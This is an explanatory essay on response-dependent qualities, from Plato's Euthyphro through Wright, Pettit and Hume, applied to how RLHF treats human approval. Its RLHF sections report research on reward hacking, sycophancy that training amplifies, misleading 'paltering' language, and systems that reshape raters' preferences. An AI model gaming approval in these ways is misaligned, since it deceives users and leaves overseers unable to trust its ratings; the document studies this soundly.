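# When Approval Makes Something Good: Response-Dependent Quality and Systems That Shape Their Judges

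## Approval as evidence of quality and approval as what quality consists of

Response-dependence is a philosophical account of properties such as being red, tasty or funny. On this account, a thing has the property because it would produce a certain response in suitable people under suitable conditions. For example, a tomato is red because it would look red to people with normal sight in good light. The philosopher Mark Johnston introduced the term in 1989, and others have since applied the idea to humour, beauty and moral value. The idea matters for artificial intelligence because developers train chatbots partly on human approval, which can be either evidence of quality or what quality consists of.

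When a panel of engineers approves the design of a footbridge, their approval is only evidence that the bridge will carry a crowd. Whether it holds depends on the steel, the spans and the joints, and if every engineer on the panel copied the same wrong figure from a table, the bridge can fall even though they all approved it. When a crowd laughs at a comedian's joke, the laughter is part of what makes the joke good, because the joke was meant to amuse people. There is no further fact about whether it is funny that a whole population of attentive listeners could get wrong.

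This does not make every laugh decisive. On the account that Levinson (1998), in *Humour*, gives, a thing is funny if appropriate people take pleasure in it for its own sake, by grasping it, and the pleasure is of a kind that often ends in laughter. A listener who misheard the last word has not grasped the joke. One who laughs because the comedian fell off the stage is not laughing at the joke at all. So a particular audience can be wrong about a particular joke, and its laughter is still evidence, but evidence of how appropriate people would react. Nor can the comedian replace the audience with a calculation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its entry on humour, describes the question of what would suffice for an object to be found funny as the field's Holy Grail. (That nobody has the formula doesn't prove that funniness depends on responses. It does explain why comedians try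 out their material on people.)

### The Euthyphro question

The distinction goes back to Plato's *Euthyphro*, a conversation between Socrates and Euthyphro, who is prosecuting his own father for murder and is sure that the gods approve. Socrates asks him what piety is. In the translation on Perseus, which uses "holy" where others use "pious", Euthyphro answers that the holy is what is dear to the gods. Socrates replies that the gods quarrel, and asks what kinds of disagreement cause lasting quarrels. He says people can settle disagreements about number by arithmetic, about size by measuring, and about weight by using scales, but disputes about right and wrong, the noble and the disgraceful, and good and bad make them enemies.

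Euthyphro revises his definition of the holy to "what all the gods love." Socrates then asks whether the gods love the holy because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* describes Socrates and Euthyphro as agreeing that an act is pious if and only if the gods love it, but disagreeing about which half of that statement explains the other. The philosopher Crispin Wright calls this the order of determination. A perfect match between the gods' love and the piety of acts can't settle the disagreement, since both explanations predict it. Socrates comes close to this point a little earlier, when he says that even a proof that all the gods condemn the killing would not teach him what holiness is.

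Socrates argues by analogy. A thing is carried because somebody carries it, and in the same way a thing is beloved because somebody loves it. But Euthyphro has granted that the gods love the holy because it is holy. Being holy and being beloved of the gods must therefore be different properties, since the gods' love makes a thing beloved but is a response to its being holy. The argument's weakness is that it depends on Euthyphro's concession. If he had insisted that the gods' love is what makes an act holy, this argument would not have refuted him, though he would then have needed to explain why they love these acts and not others.

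The bridge fits Socrates' order, since competent engineers approve it because it is sound, while the joke fits Euthyphro's, at least on Levinson's account. The first kind of quality has an *independent standard*, a fact that holds whatever the judges think, so they can all get it wrong. The second kind is a *response-dependent property*, which a thing has because suitable judges in suitable conditions would respond to it in a certain way. Pettit (2005), in *Response-Dependence Theories*, adds that one must be able to say what the suitable conditions are without defining them as whatever conditions produce the response. Otherwise the definition can be trivial, as "funny to anyone who finds it funny" is true of every joke. Wright has built a formal test for telling the two kinds apart, with colour and shape as its main examples.

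In most tasks, approval is evidence of some qualities and is what others consist of. A footbridge should be safe, but it should also look good from the river bank. An anecdote about a living politician can be funny but false. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives a clear example, a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which each sentence starts with the letter g. A few lines of code can check the letters, regardless of what readers think. Judging whether the poem is good depends mostly on readers' opinions.

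### How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a way to train a model when nobody can write down a formula for success. Lambert illustrates the need for it with two poems about an optimistic goldfish, one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one by GPT-4o, and asks which is better and how one would tell. He contrasts this with asking who the president of the United States is, which has a right answer. Developers start with a language model that has already learned to predict text and, usually, to answer questions. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides the rest of the process into four steps.

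1. **Ratings.** Annotators, who are usually paid workers, see a prompt with two or more answers and mark which they prefer. A common form is a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Some developers use eight points, which rules out ties. The preferred answer only has to beat the one beside it, so it may itself be wrong.

2. **Aggregation.** Where several annotators have judged the same answers, the developers combine their verdicts, for instance by majority vote or by recording the share who chose each answer.

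3. **Reward model.** The developers train a second model, often a copy of the first, to give any answer a single number that predicts the ratings. Write u(x, y) for the number it gives to answer y on prompt x. The usual assumption is that the probability of a rater preferring y to y′ is F(u(x, y) − u(x, y′)), where F is an S-shaped function that turns a difference into a probability. With the standard logistic function, equal scores predict an even split, a lead of one point predicts that 73% will prefer the higher answer, and a lead of two points predicts 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions match the recorded preferences as closely as possible.

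4. **Training.** The language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Most developers subtract a penalty that grows as the model's output drifts away from that of the model they began with.

The reward model stands in for the annotators because nobody could pay people to read every answer that the last step produces. Its scores only predict the annotators' preferences. A rater's choice of the sounder proof and a rater's choice of the funnier pun are both recorded as "A over B", so the method doesn't distinguish approval that is evidence of quality from approval that makes an answer good. Coyne's main recommendation is that developers split annotation into separate dimensions and treat each according to what the annotators contribute to it, since they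 may be reporting a fact in one and have a kind of authority over what counts as good in another.

When quality doesn't depend on approval, as with the bridge, developers can sometimes leave the raters out. Lambert describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer, as it can for many mathematical problems. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) makes the general argument for this approach. A model can game an approval score by producing whatever the rater rewards. With an outcome score, it can exploit only the gap between the outcome and its measurement, because the outcome "cannot be flattered". That gap is narrower, but a model can still exploit it by learning to fool the checking program.

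### Three ways a high score can mislead

**The reward model mispredicts the judges.** It gives a high score to an answer the annotators would dislike. Lambert describes models that were optimized too hard against a reward model and ended up repeating themselves, switching languages or filling the page with odd characters. He also reproduces a test that Bai and colleagues published in 2022. They split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half, using one to train the language model and the other to check it. Both scores rose together until around 150,000 training samples, when gains on the training score stopped carrying over to the other. This failure is the easiest to detect, because the judges still know what they like and developers can show them the answers.

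When an output deceives the judges, the reward model may still predict their ratings perfectly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this case mathematically, assuming unlimited data and an unrestricted reward model to eliminate prediction error. It compares the learned rewards for agreeing with a user's false claim and for correcting it. If raters tend to favour answers that affirm the user's position, the learned reward favours agreement, and further training amplifies this bias. Collecting more ratings of the same sort would not help.

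*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. After RLHF, more than 80% of its answers received the top rating from evaluators, which the paper reports as a 48% increase over the baseline. On a benchmark of political neutrality, weasel words rose by about 9.8%, empty rhetoric by 6.1%, unverified claims by 4.2%, and paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, by 4.1%. Satisfaction and misleading language rose together, but the results don't show how many evaluators would have withdrawn the top rating had they known more. Without that, we can't tell whether an evaluator was deceived or simply liked the style.

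**The system changes the judges.** The reward model is accurate and nobody holds a false belief, but the raters' tastes have changed. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) illustrates this with a recommender system that optimises for immediate enjoyment. The recommender shows more and more short, fast, stimulating material, which over time may shorten people's attention spans and put them off anything long. Their approval of short clips is then sincere, but the recommender helped produce it.

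Ratings can change without any change in what people like. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people compared short journeys by a vehicle that loses a point for each move, gains one for a coin and gains fifty for reaching its goal. One journey can earn more points while another shows better decisions. The researchers could influence which of these people based their comparisons on by displaying extra calculations, by training them or, in some settings, just by rewording the question. They meant to change only how people expressed their preferences, not the preferences themselves. So a developer who sees approval rise has to ask whether the raters' preferences have changed or only how they express them.

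Ratings also do not reliably show that influence has occurred. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of personalised AI advice, found that the AI changed what participants did but detected no corresponding change in how they evaluated it. The paper compares this result with two earlier studies, where influence came with warmer evaluations in one and worse evaluations in the other. The study concerned decisions, not taste, and failing to detect a change does not show that there was none. Still, an evaluation that relies only on ratings could miss this kind of influence.

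### What information can and cannot correct

The distinction between deceived judges and changed ones hardly matters for a bridge. Forged test results might deceive the engineers, or years of promotions for lenient colleagues might make the panel lenient enough to approve beams that are too thin. Either way, they approve a bad bridge, and a load test will show that it is bad.

Laughter at a joke can be an unreliable guide to its quality. Suppose a comedian tells a story as something that happened to her that morning, and the room laughs partly because it believes her. Someone then reveals that she bought the story from a writer. Some listeners now find it flat, and others still think it funny. In both cases their informed reaction is the better guide to the joke, because it no longer depends on a false belief.

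Suppose a program sends a daily joke to the same thousand subscribers and is rewarded for laughs. It might learn to write better jokes. It might also train its audience without anyone intending it. A year of the same type of pun could teach people to expect the pun, enjoy spotting it and lose patience with anything slower, so that they laugh more. If the subscribers then learned how the program works, what it was rewarded for and how their own tastes had shifted, they might go on laughing, because they had not been mistaken about the puns. A subscriber might resent what she learned and try to recover her old taste. But she would have learned something about the program and about herself, and the pun may still be as funny to her as before.

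Let A(x, j) be the approval that output x gets from judge j, and let Q(x) be the quality of x. A system can raise A by improving x or by altering j. For a bridge, Q is the load it will bear and A is an estimate of it, so altering j spoils the estimate without changing Q. For a joke, Q is the approval it gets from suitable judges in suitable conditions, so altering those judges changes Q too.

This is why it is hard to say what went wrong with the puns. A joke is funny if it amuses suitable listeners. The puns amuse the subscribers, who are sober, attentive and fully informed, and who get the joke. So the puns are funny, the score is accurate, and the program has done what its developers trained it to do. Anyone who calls this a failure has to reject one of those steps or find the fault elsewhere.

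One could argue that the subscribers are no longer suitable judges and that the audience of last January sets the standard. But that audience's taste was also shaped by school friends and television, among other things, and it isn't obvious why those influences should count and the program's should not. Pettit's requirement helps only a little, by stopping the program's defenders from defining a suitable listener as one who laughs at the puns. The subscribers meet any ordinary list of conditions, and would fail only if the list included a condition on how a listener acquired her taste.

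The other route is to object to the process without calling the puns unfunny. *Constructive Alignment* proposes "bounded influence", a cap on how far a system may move a person's preferences over a given period and a second cap on how fast. The proposal treats preference change as natural and is concerned with large or rapid shifts that the system drives, especially those that leave the person worse off. It needs a baseline, however, and the right one varies. For a teaching system, *Constructive Alignment* suggests, the baseline might be the influence of a human tutor. Judging whether the subscriber is worse off also requires an independent standard again, this time for how the subscriber's life is going.

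*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) objects to changes in users' preferences based on whose ends the changes serve. It uses the term "preference laundering" for cases where a system appears to serve a user's wishes while shaping them towards its own objectives, such as commercially valuable ones. This objection applies strongly to a shopping assistant that slowly teaches its users to want whatever earns the most. It is weaker against the program that sends the puns, because its only objective was to make subscribers laugh, which is what they signed up for.

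## Colour and shape: a test for whether judgement fixes the fact

People with good eyesight judge that a ripe tomato is red and that a bathroom tile is square, and both judgements are correct. This agreement between judgement and fact leaves the *Euthyphro* question open. The traditional view is that the tile would be square whatever anyone thought, while the tomato's redness depends partly on how it looks to people. Crispin Wright devised a test that supports this view with an argument, and the test can also be applied to qualities people are less sure about.

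### The basic equation and the chameleon

Wright first writes the match in a standard form, which he calls the basic equation:

x is F if and only if S judges that x is F, under conditions C.

Here x is any object, F is a quality such as being red or square, and S is the judge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wright uses judgements rather than sensations or laughter because he wants the test to cover subjects such as morality and politics, where a reaction like nausea or amusement is too simple to stand in for an opinion.

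Wright sets conditions on colour judgements because people misjudge colours in bad light. The surface must be in full view, in good light, fairly still and not too far away. Good light means the light outdoors, out of shadow, at noon on a cloudy summer's day. The judge must know which object is in question, look at it attentively, have normal eyesight and a clear head, understand the colour word, and have no doubt that all of these conditions hold. Wright deliberately uses statistically normal conditions rather than ideal ones.

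The example of a chameleon shows that the basic equation is faulty. Suppose a red chameleon is sitting on a green carpet in a dark room. Judging its colour under normal conditions requires switching on the light, but the chameleon then turns green to match the carpet, and any normal judge says it is green. If the equation concerns what a judge would say if conditions were normal, it implies that the chameleon is green while the room is still dark, when it is in fact red. Mark Johnston calls this the problem of altering, in which creating the conditions for a good judgement can change the thing being judged.

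Wright's repair is to move the conditions to the front:

If conditions C hold, then x is F if and only if S judges that x is F.

He calls this a provisional equation. With the light on, the chameleon is green and the judge says so, but the equation implies nothing about its colour when the light is off. Hindriks (2006) writes in *Acceptance-dependence* that the repair seems to require a loss of generality, since the new equation leaves open which things are red outside normal conditions.

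The mistake in the chameleon example can occur in other cases too. Wright (1996), in *Response to Commentators*, discusses the idea that a statement is true if and only if an omniscient being, supposing there were one, would believe it. Apply this to the statement "There is an omniscient being". If there were such a being, it would believe that statement, so the idea implies that an omniscient being exists. Supposing that the being exists changes whether the statement is true, as the light changed the chameleon's colour. Wright makes the same repair by saying that if there were an omniscient being, it would believe all and only the truths that would hold in that case.

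### Four conditions on the equation

A provisional equation still shows only that good judgements match the facts. Wright holds that if the equation meets four conditions, good judgements determine which things are red rather than just tracking which things are.

The equation must be true a priori, meaning that anyone who has the concept can see that it is true just by thinking about it. This rules out matches between judgement and fact that people had to discover. *Wright on rule-following, response-dependence, and self-knowledge* (2004), a set of lecture notes, explains why. If people knew of the match only from experience, they could imagine everyone judging in the best conditions and still getting the answer wrong. They would then be imagining that something other than judgement fixes the fact.

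The conditions must also meet Pettit's requirement of being substantial, meaning that they can't be defined as whatever produces the response. Yates (2008), in *Response-Dependence*, gives an example of what this rules out. If good conditions are defined as those that lead to correct judgements of shape, and good judges as people who identify shapes accurately by sight, then it is a priori that square things look square to good judges in good conditions, but only because the definitions guarantee it. When Yates replaces those phrases with "well illuminated and in plain view" and "statistically normal subjects", the claim may still be true, but nobody can know it by reflection alone. Wright avoids ideal conditions for the same reason, since "ideal" would mean ideal for getting the colour right.

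Independence requires that the conditions assume nothing about which things have the quality. Suppose one condition for judging a thing's colour were that its colour stay the same while the judge looks. The thing would then have a colour before anyone judged it, fixed by something other than the judgement. Wright allows the word "red" to appear on both sides of the equation because he is trying to find out how judgements about red things relate to their being red, not to define red in other terms.

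Finally, there must be no better explanation of why the equation meets the other three conditions than that the judgements settle the facts. Wright's example of a case that fails this condition is pain. Provided that Ann has the concepts she needs to form the judgement, she is in pain if and only if she judges that she is. We can know this by reflection, and the proviso is substantial and assumes nothing about whether she is in pain. The equation therefore meets the other three conditions, but the better explanation is that people don't mistake their own pains. When Ann stubs her toe, she knows at once that it hurts, but her judgement doesn't make it hurt. This condition is harder to check than the others, since nobody can be sure of having thought of every rival explanation.

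### Why red passes and square fails

According to Wright, red meets all four conditions. Anyone who understands the word knows, without looking at anything, that in daylight, at a sensible distance, the red things are the ones that normal, attentive people judge to be red. They need to look only to find out whether a particular scarf is red. The conditions for judging concern light, distance and eyesight, not whether the verdict is correct. They don't assume that the scarf keeps one colour, since a single look is normally enough. Wright finds no better explanation for these facts than that the judgements settle which things are red.

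People can still be wrong about colours. Someone who buys a coat under an orange street lamp may misjudge its colour, and Hindriks points out that a whole community of normal people could be mistaken if the conditions were not normal. Only judgements made in normal conditions fix what colour a thing is.

Even those judgements can conflict. Imagine a row of paint cards that runs from red to orange in tiny steps. Two people with normal sight, in good light, disagree about whether one of the middle cards is still red. If both verdicts settled the matter, the card would be both red and not red. Wright therefore counts a judgement as best only if the other well-placed judges agree with it. There can then be a last card that people know to be red, followed by one that looks just like it but that nobody knows to be red or not. Something similar may happen when equally good annotators split over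 two chatbot answers. A majority vote would give the developers a label, but it wouldn't show that the minority had made a mistake.

The concept of squareness has trouble meeting the independence condition. A square tile looks like a trapezium from the doorway, so a judge has to view it from several positions. The tile must not change shape while the judge moves, as it might if it were made of soft clay. But requiring its shape to stay the same assumes that it has a shape before the judge reaches a verdict. To avoid requiring the shape to stay the same for long, Wright considers placing several judges around the tile at the same moment and accepting the verdict that most of them reach.

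Even so, "square" fails the a priori condition, because measurement can show that a visual judgement is wrong. A square has four equal sides and four right angles, and anyone can check these with a ruler and a set square. Suppose judges on every side of a tile, all in good light, agree that it is square, but a ruler shows that two of its sides are clearly longer than the others. Then all the judges are wrong. Visual judgements usually match measurements, but people know this from experience, not from the meaning of "square". Judgements of shape therefore track the facts, as does the engineers' approval of the footbridge, which a load test can check as a ruler checks the tile.

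Colour has no equivalent of the ruler, which can show that everyone has misjudged a shape. If a paint shop's colour meter read green for a scarf that every normal observer judged red in daylight, the shop would conclude that the meter was faulty.

### Johnston's dispositions and Pettit's concepts

Johnston's version of response-dependence uses dispositions instead of judgements. A disposition is a tendency to do something in certain circumstances. A glass is fragile because it would break if dropped, even if nobody ever drops it. Johnston proposed in 1992 that red is likewise the disposition to look red to standard perceivers under standard conditions. On this account, a tomato in a locked cupboard is red because it would look red if someone took it out. Yates also treats response-dependence as a claim about properties, here about what redness is, not only about how people think of it.

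Philip Pettit, by contrast, holds that response-dependence belongs to the concept, meaning the way people pick out the property. In Yates's summary of his theory, people learn "red" from examples, relying on a natural tendency to have certain sensations when they see red things. When they disagree, they look for what went wrong, such as tinted glasses or failing light, and learn to discount it. Normal conditions are those that this practice does not rule out. Ordinary speakers can do this without a notion of normal conditions, and only the theorist writes down the equation.

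On Pettit's view, people detect redness through their sensations, but redness itself is whichever property produces those sensations under normal conditions. His theory leaves open whether that property is a physical feature of surfaces that a scientist could describe without mentioning people. In a 2002 paper, Jackson and Pettit added that people's responses might not converge on any single property, so the word "red" could fail to pick one out.

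The two accounts can have different implications when the judges change. Suppose an operation swapped everyone's sensations of red and green. On the plain dispositional account, grass would become red, unless the account ties colour to the responses people actually have now. If "red" picks out a feature of surfaces, as it may on Pettit's account, grass would stay green and only look red. Yates doesn't share the common intuition that the grass would stay green, so the example does not settle which account is right.

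### The missing explanation, and other objections

Johnston himself produced one of the best-known objections, the missing explanation argument, which concerns the a priori condition. Yates notes that Johnston later gave up his dispositional theory of colour, partly because of this argument.

Suppose it is a priori and necessary that a thing is red if and only if it is disposed to look red to normal observers in normal conditions. People also believe that a tomato is disposed to look red to such observers *because* it is red. That belief is part of thinking of colour as something people see. Johnston relies on the principle that if two statements are equivalent a priori and necessarily, substituting one for the other should not turn a true explanation into an empty one. But after the substitution, the tomato is disposed to look red to normal observers because it is disposed to look red to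 normal observers, which explains nothing. So either the equivalence fails or redness doesn't explain why things look red, and Johnston rejects the equivalence. The lecture notes suggest that the argument does not apply to concepts such as *nauseating*, since "it makes him sick because it is nauseating" explains little in the first place.

The best reply comes from Peter Menzies and Pettit. They argue that the question of why a tomato is disposed to look red can mean two things. It can mean "What is it about the tomato that gives it this disposition?", and answering that it has the disposition would be empty. But it can also mean "Why does the tomato look red to people?" Answering that it is disposed to look red is then informative, because it might have been a green tomato under a red lamp. Saying that a glass broke because it was fragile also gives some information, since it might have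 been a strong glass hit by a hammer. Menzies and Pettit hold that seeing colours requires only explanations of this informative kind.

The reply also works for jokes. "They laughed because it was funny" is informative even if being funny is a disposition to amuse, because they might have laughed for another reason, such as the comedian falling off the stage.

Johnston answered that seeing a colour requires the stronger explanation, in which redness accounts for the tomato's having the disposition at all. Yates instead doubts whether dispositions cause anything. If a fragile glass *must* break in the right circumstances, then its fragility and its breaking are not separate, as a cause and its effect are supposed to be. People would then project colours onto the world rather than detect them in it. A defender can answer that the tomato's surface is the cause, and that mentioning the disposition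 locates this cause in the tomato rather than in the lamp. This seems enough to meet the charge of emptiness, though it concedes that the disposition itself has no causal power.

Timothy Williamson objects that the a priori condition is too strict. He asks how a Stone Age man could have refuted, by reflection alone, the idea that colour is as basic a property as shape and causes people's best opinions about it. Wright replies that his account doesn't require the man to be able to do this. Even if best opinion partly fixes which things are red, scientists may later find that red things share a single underlying nature, and people could then treat "red" as a word for that nature. Colour words are distinctive because people could go on using them in good faith even if scientists found no such nature. The reply is plausible, but it makes passing the test less conclusive than it first seemed,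 because red can pass and still turn out to be a real physical kind. This brings Wright closer to Pettit.

### Questions to ask of a rating task

The test applies to chatbot answers as well as to tiles. Anyone setting up a rating task can ask the following questions about each quality the raters will judge.

1. **Can one describe the good raters and the good conditions without mentioning the right verdict?** "Annotators who can tell a good poem from a bad one" won't do, because it makes their approval correct by definition. "Fluent readers with ten minutes and no stake in the result" will.

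2. **Does the description assume that something else has already settled the quality?** If annotators can rate the accuracy of an answer only with the correct answer in front of them, accuracy doesn't depend on their ratings.

3. **If all the good raters agreed, could anything else show that they were wrong?** For the first letters in the goldfish poem, a program could. For the poem's charm, it is hard to say what could.

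4. **If nothing could, is there another reason why the raters don't go wrong?** A user who rates how anxious an answer made her feel can hardly be mistaken, but, as with pain, her rating only reports the feeling.

5. **Does the quality depend on how people did respond, or on how suitable people would?** Hindriks argues that a thing is popular in a group only if many of its members actually like it. Red is different, since a stone that nobody has ever seen can be red. A count of approving clicks comes close to measuring popularity, but it is only evidence that a joke is funny.

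6. **Does anything in the process change the thing or the judge?** Switching on the light changes the chameleon and leaves the judge as she was. The program that sends daily puns changes the subscriber, and Wright's conditions would not exclude her, because they describe a judge only at the moment when she judges.

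## Wine tasters and literary readers: which judges count, and in what conditions

Wright could use ordinary people as his judges of colour because nearly everyone can see that a ripe tomato is red. Most people are less reliable judges of wine or novels, so philosophers who tie the quality of these things to people's responses tend to choose better-than-average judges, and then have to say what makes those judges better.

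The best-known attempt to say which judges count is by the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in his essay *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). He borrows a story from *Don Quixote* in which two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen give their opinion of a cask of old wine. Both call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the cask is emptied and an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom.

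Each taster detected a flavor and also decided that the wine was good. The key was in the cask whether or not anyone could taste it, so emptying the cask gave an independent check on their claims about leather and iron. But finding the key couldn't show that the wine was good. A third taster who noticed the iron and enjoyed it would have been just as right about what was in the cask.

Hume holds that beauty, like sweetness, belongs to people's feelings and not to objects, but that certain qualities in objects are naturally suited to produce those feelings. A taster who misses some of these qualities is responding to only part of the wine, which is a reason to give her verdict less weight.

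In literature, Hume says, the rules of composition play the role of the key. A good critic can show a bad one a rule, get him to admit that it explains his pleasure in other works, and then show that it applies to the work he misjudged. But the rules are only generalisations about what has pleased people in many countries and ages, and Hume says that if supposed faults turn out to please, they can't be faults. So a reader's response is checked against other people's responses, whereas the key would have been in the cask even if nobody had tasted the wine.

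### Hume's five marks of a true judge

Hume argues that the joint verdict of true judges is the standard of taste, and he gives five marks of such a judge. He takes seriously the view that all feelings are equally right, since a feeling isn't a claim about the world and so can't be false. But he thinks ranking the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton is as absurd as saying that a molehill is as high as Tenerife.

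- **Delicacy** is the ability to notice small ingredients in a mixture, as the two kinsmen did.
- **Practice** includes reading the same work more than once. Hume says that a first reading is hurried and confused, and that some florid, superficial beauty pleases at first but soon palls.
- **Comparison** matters because someone who has seen only crude paintings will admire a crude painting.
- **Freedom from prejudice** requires a critic to set aside friendship or enmity with the author and to adopt the point of view of the audience the work was meant for.
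- **Good sense** lets a critic see how the parts fit together and whether the work achieves its purpose, such as persuading in a speech or instructing in a history.

Critics have charged Hume with circularity. If good books are those that true judges approve, and true judges are those who approve good books, the definition is empty in the way Pettit's requirement rules out. Some of Hume's marks of a true judge leave him open to this charge. He says that a judge must become acquainted with "superior beauties" through comparison, and that the best test of delicacy is to appeal to established models of excellence.

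Hume anticipates part of the problem by asking how anyone could tell true judges from pretenders. He replies that this is a question of fact, not of feeling. Without deciding whether a book is good, one can find out whether a reviewer has read widely, noticed that the narrator contradicts himself, or is related to the author. Hume identifies the model works by lasting admiration. Homer pleased Athens and Rome, and was still admired in Paris and London two thousand years later.

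This breaks the circle, but the standard now depends on the public's long-run responses as well as on the judges, and the two might disagree. Lasting admiration also has causes other than merit. For example, schools that teach Homer to every generation help produce the readers who admire him.

An ordinary reader might also ask why she should care what a true judge enjoys. Hume answers that many people who see little in a work by themselves can enjoy a fine passage once someone points it out, so a true judge can guide her to pleasures she could have. When tastes differ because of age or temperament, Hume thinks neither side is wrong. He suggests that a person's favourite author may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and says there is no standard for deciding between them.

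### Normal judges and ideal ones

In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth idealised the judge much further than Hume had. He proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine them all, has no personal interests or passions that favour anyone, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that what is good for a particular person is what she would want her actual self to want if she were fully informed and made no mistakes in reasoning. The fully informed self acts as an adviser, so she may want her actual self to buy a guidebook to Lisbon even though she has no use for one herself.

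A developer can question statistically normal judges, but if the whole population fails to taste the iron in the wine, their verdicts won't reveal the failure. Idealized responders can correct such failures, but nobody can consult them. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) argues that without some idealization, whatever a person approves is automatically right for her, so she can never learn that she was mistaken. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) describes someone who would love pineapple but has never tasted it and doesn't want to. Her lack of desire doesn't show that pineapple would do her no good.

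### Enoch's objection to idealizing

In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch asks what entitles people to correct responses if they think those responses make things valuable. Sobel sets out Enoch's argument and replies to it.

Enoch uses the example of a watch. It makes sense to charge the battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a charged watch tracks the time better. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery wouldn't matter, because any reading would be correct. Likewise, it makes sense to inform or calm a judge if her response tracks a value that is already there, but someone who thinks her response creates the value can't give this reason.

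Enoch also considers the defence that theories with idealized responders give more plausible verdicts. He replies that many possible theories would fit those verdicts equally well, so a good theory needs something else in its favour. Another defence is that people already trust informed desires more than ignorant ones. Enoch thinks they do so because they implicitly believe in independent values, which information helps them find. He concedes that his argument does not work against philosophers who want to revise the ordinary idea of value instead of describing it. Sobel points out that many leading defenders of idealization have wanted to revise it.

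Sobel replies with the example of an ice-cream tasting. To find out which flavour someone likes best, a tester might have her cleanse her palate between samples, vary their order and make sure that she isn't tasting toothpaste. The tester need not decide beforehand which flavour she should like best. These precautions ensure that she is responding to what the ice cream is really like, which is why her response then has more authority.

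A defender of response-dependence can accept that the tasting tracks which flavour she is disposed to like. Enoch could call this an independent fact, but it is a fact about her responses. Jurjako makes a related reply in *Normative Reasons*, arguing that colours could be response-dependent and still allow some idealization, and that when people ordinarily talk about reasons, they presuppose only that people can get things wrong. Enoch was not persuaded and wrote a rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

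Sobel's reply works well for toothpaste, but it less clearly justifies Hume's demand for practice. A year of tasting may teach someone to notice more in a wine, but it may also change what she likes. If her taste changes, the accuracy of her impressions can't show that the new taste is better.

### Whether a fully informed self exists

Full-information accounts also assume that one person could take in all the relevant information. Sobel, who later defended idealization against Enoch, questioned this assumption in 1994, as did Connie Rosati in 1995.

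Rosati argues that knowing what a life would be like means knowing it from the inside, which requires a particular character. The traits that would let someone appreciate life as a nun may prevent her from appreciating life as a soldier. Changing her until she can appreciate both may produce a different person, and it is unclear why that person's preferences should have authority over the original person.

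Sobel adds that some experiences depend on not knowing about other experiences. He considers having someone live each life in turn, forget it, and recover all the memories at the end, but he doubts that this would produce a single point of view with a single ranking of the lives.

Novels raise the same difficulty on a small scale. Nobody can be surprised by the ending of a detective story and also know it in advance, and a reader who is surprised may rate the book differently from one who already knows. Hume largely avoids this by asking for several well-practised judges instead of one who has experienced everything, but he then has to accept that they may disagree without any of them being at fault.

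### Fixing the standard to present responses

Rigidification deals with changes in the judges by tying a property to the responses people actually have now. On the plain dispositional account, swapping everyone's sensations of red and green overnight would make grass red. If being red instead means being disposed to look red to normal observers *as they actually are now*, grass would stay green and everyone would mistakenly see it as red.

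The same move applies to the program that sends daily puns. If being funny means amusing people as they are today, the program can't make its puns funny by training its subscribers to laugh at them.

One objection is that "now" refers to different times for different speakers. Children born after the change would learn the word "red" from grass. If they tied it to their own present responses, they would have as much right to call grass red as people today have to call tomatoes red. Rigidification gives neither group a reason to think the other is mistaken.

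Tying the standard to present responses blocks improvement as well as corruption. If what Hume's reader likes at twenty sets the standard, her love of Tacitus at fifty is a mistake. And, as with last January's subscribers, it isn't clear why present responses deserve special status.

Developers do something similar when they train a model on ratings collected at one time. The model can't raise its score by changing the raters afterwards, because their new opinions don't count towards it. But if people's tastes later change for good reasons, the score will be out of date.

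### Expert and lay readers of AI writing

Hume's claim that practised judges respond differently can be tested. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master of fine arts (MFA) programmes, to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 famous authors. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same task with the same instructions and sample passages. For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on each author's books.

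Readers then compared a human passage with an AI passage without knowing which was which. They chose the better written one or, with the original author's passage in front of them, the one closer to that author's style. The 28 writers were the expert judges, though never of their own work, and 516 college-educated people were the general readers. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means readers favoured the AI passage. Agreement is measured by Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when readers agree no more than chance predicts and 1 when they agree completely.

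| Question and readers | Odds ratio, prompted AI | Odds ratio, fine-tuned AI | Agreement, prompted | Agreement, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing quality, experts | 0.13 | 1.87 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Writing quality, general readers | 1.82 | 5.42 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Closeness to style, experts | 0.16 | 8.16 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Closeness to style, general readers | 1.06 | 16.65 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The ratios make the preferences look stronger than they were. For writing quality, a ratio of 1.87 means an expert had a 58% chance of choosing the fine-tuned AI passage, and 5.42 means a general reader had a 70% chance. Still, general readers favoured fine-tuned AI by a wider margin than experts did, and the two groups disagreed about the same passages from AI that had only been prompted. The models are now old, so experts might rate a newer model that has only been prompted more highly.

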